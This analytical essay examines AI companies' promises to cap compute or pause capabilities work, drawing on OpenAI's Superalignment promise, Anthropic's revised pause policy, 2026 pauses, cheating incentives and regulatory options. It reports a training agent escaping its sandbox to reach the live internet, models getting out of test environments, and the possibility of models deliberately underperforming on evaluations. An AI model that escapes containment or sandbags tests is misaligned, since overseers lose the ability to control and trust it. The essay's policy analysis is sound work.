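No law in force in December 2026 limits how much compute a company may use for capabilities research, so for now such a ceiling exists only where a company promises to keep one. AI companies have made several related promises since 2023 and have dropped or missed some of them. They have also paused work without having promised to. Five questions help to judge what a promise of this kind is worth:

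1. Does the company state an amount?
2. Does it define the base, meaning the total that a percentage applies to or the models that a pause covers?
3. Can outsiders see whether the company complies?
4. What would a breach cost the company?
5. Who can change the promise?

Some public statements are too vague to check. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Unless OpenAI says how much it will slow down, nobody can show that it failed to do so.

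### What companies promised and what they did

| Promise or decision | Amount | Base | What outsiders could see | Cost of a breach | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: compute for alignment research | 20%, over four years | Compute "secured to date", a total OpenAI did not publish | Nothing, until staff spoke to journalists | Bad press and lost staff | OpenAI's managers |
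| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026: pause if safeguards fell behind | No fixed length | Models above set capability levels | Anthropic's own published tests | Reputation | Anthropic, with its board's approval |
| OpenAI, August 2026: pause | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning | OpenAI's own statements | Reputation | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026: pause | Until OpenAI had closed and tested a security gap | Its "most capable models" | OpenAI's own statements | Reputation | OpenAI |
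| Anthropic, November 2026: delay | At least six weeks | Start of pretraining for its next model | Anthropic's statements, and possibly METR's team inside the company | Reputation, and perhaps lawsuits by investors | Anthropic |

OpenAI made its 2023 promise to Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after both team leaders resigned.

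Fortune's sources also said OpenAI had never made clear whether the team should get 20% every year or 5% in each of the four years. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that was roughly the base, 20% for four years is 720 million chip-hours and 5% is 180 million. The base also stayed fixed while the company grew. Twenty per cent of the 2023 fleet is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, so by the end of 2025 OpenAI could have kept even the more generous version of its promise while giving the team only 1.2% of its compute.

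Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. According to TIME, the new policy commits Anthropic to a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic openly revised its commitment rather than breaking it, but the result was much the same for anyone who had relied on the original.

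OpenAI's pauses followed specific events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills. The September pause began after an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web during a training run reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for more gaps. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

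The September pause had a clear scope and a condition for ending it, but OpenAI alone decided whether it had met that condition. Outsiders had little evidence to judge by, since ChatGPT and the company's public services ran as usual. They cannot be sure how many pauses there have been. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) calls this one OpenAI's second within three months. But Altman said in July, as Axios reported, that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, and OpenAI announced another pause in August.

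Anthropic took similar steps after its models got out of test environments. 北京商报 reports that the company stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

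### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, announced on 30 November, does better than most on the first question. Anthropic moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The baseline is weaker because Anthropic had not published its training schedule, so outsiders have only its word that the run would otherwise have started in November.

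Lifland and his colleagues estimate that delaying a training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. Research continues during the six weeks, so the run starts late but with better methods. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

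Both descriptions can be right, since Amodei is talking about a commercial race and the forecasters about when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also says it wants the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. Six weeks may help with that even if the arrival date barely moves. The company also backed the delay by moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related work, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

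A smaller-sounding promise in the same essay may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, this wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the same wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. The wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it recurs with every new model and slows the research itself.

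Critics find both steps far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic has so far promised nothing close to that much time.

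### Why a company may break a ceiling it meant to keep

In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman insists that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He may well mean it, but a company's circumstances can change after it makes a promise, and three changes are easy to foresee.

If a company with a three-month lead slows to half speed while its competitors keep their pace, it loses the lead in six months. Its managers can then argue, and may sincerely believe, that their restraint no longer protects anyone because someone less careful will build the dangerous system first. Kaplan gave a similar reason for dropping Anthropic's commitment.

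Revenue from compute also grows, and its effect on a commitment depends on what the commitment limits. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute. The more a chip can earn, the more revenue a company gives up by reserving it for safety research. OpenAI's alignment team was in this position. A cap on total capacity becomes harder to keep for the same reason. A cap on capabilities research is easier to keep at first, since the company can use the freed chips to earn money. But customers move to better models, so after a year or two the company may blame the cap for falling sales.

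Finally, a company can exceed an internal budget without anyone deciding to. OpenAI's research leaders have described reranking their projects every month or two. If managers allow reasonable-looking exceptions that add half a percentage point each month, a 20% share becomes 26% within a year.

Companies also have incentives to keep their promises. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism can also reward only practices that outsiders can observe, and they cannot yet observe a company's research share.

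Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, ABC News reported. One day's price is poor evidence of how investors view such limits, and a delay that sets progress back two or three days gives shareholders little reason to sell. They might react differently to a ceiling that cut capabilities research by three-quarters.

### Making a promise harder to break

The lightest remedy is liability for false reports, but existing fines are too small to deter them alone. A company that thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught would expect to lose only $200,000 under California's SB 53, which has a maximum fine of $1 million. Investors could claim far more in damages now that Anthropic has sold $81 billion of shares to the public. But shareholders can normally recover money only if a false statement caused them a loss, and secretly exceeding a research cap might make the company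 more valuable until someone found out.

Liability of this kind also leaves a company free to drop its ceiling, as long as it says so. Amodei wants a broader form of liability to survive any new law, so that a company that follows the rules still has to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, partly because no company could pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

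A promise can instead depend on what rivals do. Fudan University summarises a proposal in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, provided that this could be effectively verified. The invented numbers below show a company's monthly gain in each situation.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

In any single month the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off slowing. Repeated checks can change this. Suppose each company slows only as long as the other does, and a breach takes d months to detect. A company that cheats gains 1 a month until its rival finds out. Both then race, and it loses 2 a month for the rest of the agreement. With R months left, cheating pays if

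d > 2 × (R − d), which is the same as R < 1.5 × d

If detection takes three months, the company profits from cheating only in the last four and a half months. If reports come every two weeks and auditors catch a breach immediately, it profits only in about the last three weeks. Faster audits therefore make the promise more credible. A fixed end date weakens it, because each company expects the other to cheat near the end and wants to cheat first.

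These payoffs assume the companies can return to an even race. If a few months of cheating could produce a decisive lead, the later losses would not deter anyone. The AI Futures Project thinks companies that trust the same risk assessments could gradually de-escalate in a similar way, but calls this very fragile because any of them could go back to racing. American antitrust law is another obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

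Another remedy is to give the power to change the promise to someone the ceiling does not restrict. Anthropic's board already had to approve changes to its safety policy, but this did not stop the revision of February 2026. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board is a weak safeguard for a ceiling if it answers to the same investors and employees as the managers, because the ceiling costs those investors and employees money.

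Outside trustees with a veto over one narrow question, such as whether to raise the research cap, would be harder to push aside. A notice period would also help. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic has mentioned as a loose model for pausing AI, let either side withdraw on six months' notice. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The notice period did not save the treaty, but it gave other governments time to prepare. A company that had to give 90 days' public notice before raising its ceiling would at least be unable to raise it in a rush.

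A statutory limit is the strongest commitment, because it binds rivals in the same country and only the legislature can repeal it. OpenAI seems to accept part of this reasoning. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies combined with government measures that change their incentives, and promises concrete proposals for pacing soon. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Laws can change too, but executive orders change faster, and the American reporting rule for large training runs, which was set by executive order, lasted 15 months.

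### Capability thresholds, safety cases and perplexity

Lifland calls a limit unconditional if it applies all the time, like a 10% cap on research compute, and conditional if it applies only when something else happens. Companies' safety policies mostly use triggers other than compute.

Limits tied to a capability threshold depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's policy has a threshold for hacking, called Critical, which covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused some work and slowed the model's development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concludes that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

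The threshold led OpenAI to change what it did before it was certain, which no published compute ceiling has done. It also identified a dangerous model, which a ceiling could not have distinguished from a harmless one of the same size. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and ran the tests itself. Evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did over one for AI research. And a company could train a model to perform badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect this by training the model further on similar tasks and checking the company's research for signs of it.

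A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. OpenAI's September pause shows how a safety case can trigger a decision to stop. The company's safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI had a stated reason to stop. The monitoring worked and raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but OpenAI discovered that its safety case was wrong only because the agent got out.

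Regulators could go further and limit the risk itself. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, each of three companies is allowed an average risk of about 1% a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The combined risk reaches 40% in about 17 months, compared with the 75% that the group assumes for development at full speed. The group admits that the number is enormous and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American aviation rules allow. Unlike a compute ceiling, a risk limit would reward companies for safer designs and for withdrawing a misbehaving model. But it depends on assessors' judgement, so companies would press them for low estimates and a hostile government could press them for high ones. For now, Lifland prefers caps on research compute.

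OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would require safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which restates pretraining loss in a more intuitive form:

perplexity = e^loss

Here the loss is the model's average error per token, in natural-logarithm units. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

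Unlike a FLOP ceiling, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as training methods improve, because it measures the finished result. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he objected that the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity doesn't capture, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. Even if a released model meets the limit, an unreleased one may not, so a verifier would still need to know what else the company had trained.

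None of these triggers replaces the others, because a compute cap can restrain research that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous, while a capability threshold or safety case can stop a particular model that fits under the cap. It is easier to hold a company to the cap than to the others, at least if an auditor can determine what counts as capabilities research.

### Capture, lost benefits and China

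Within days of the July letter, critics accused its signers of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and asked why the companies did not simply stop. The AI Daily Brief lists these objections in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) and finds merit in all of them.

Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow AI was genuine.

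The design of a ceiling can make this problem better or worse. A percentage cap preserves the leader's advantage. Under a 19% cap, a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents may use 323,000 for capabilities research, while one with 100,000 may use 19,000. An equal absolute cap would remove that advantage, and the largest companies would probably fight it hardest. The proposed SB 27 would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion, protecting newcomers until their spending reaches that threshold. Independent auditors and a public record of companies' lobbying would address more of Karpf's complaint than any promise by the companies.

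A cap on capabilities research would delay the benefits that only better models can provide. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, has described what such a delay could mean, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Existing models would remain available under a cap and might become cheaper, because companies would have more chips for customers.

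How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would end them all. A one-year delay loses a fiftieth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about two percentage points. On this calculation, someone who puts the whole risk below 2% should reject the delay, because it couldn't lower the risk by enough. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept it if the time is likely to be well spent. The calculation leaves out the people who would die during the delay and get none of the later benefits, which counts against delaying. It also leaves out that a catastrophe could destroy much more than the benefits of AI, which counts in favor.

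For a domestic ceiling, the objection about China is the hardest to answer. By most estimates, American companies are at most about a year ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead might only give China better models to steal. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

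That last answer reassures people worried about China, but it makes the ceiling less reliable as a commitment. Companies would have a strong motive to announce that China was catching up, so the government would need its own evidence before lifting the limit. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. One signer of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that the approach works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".
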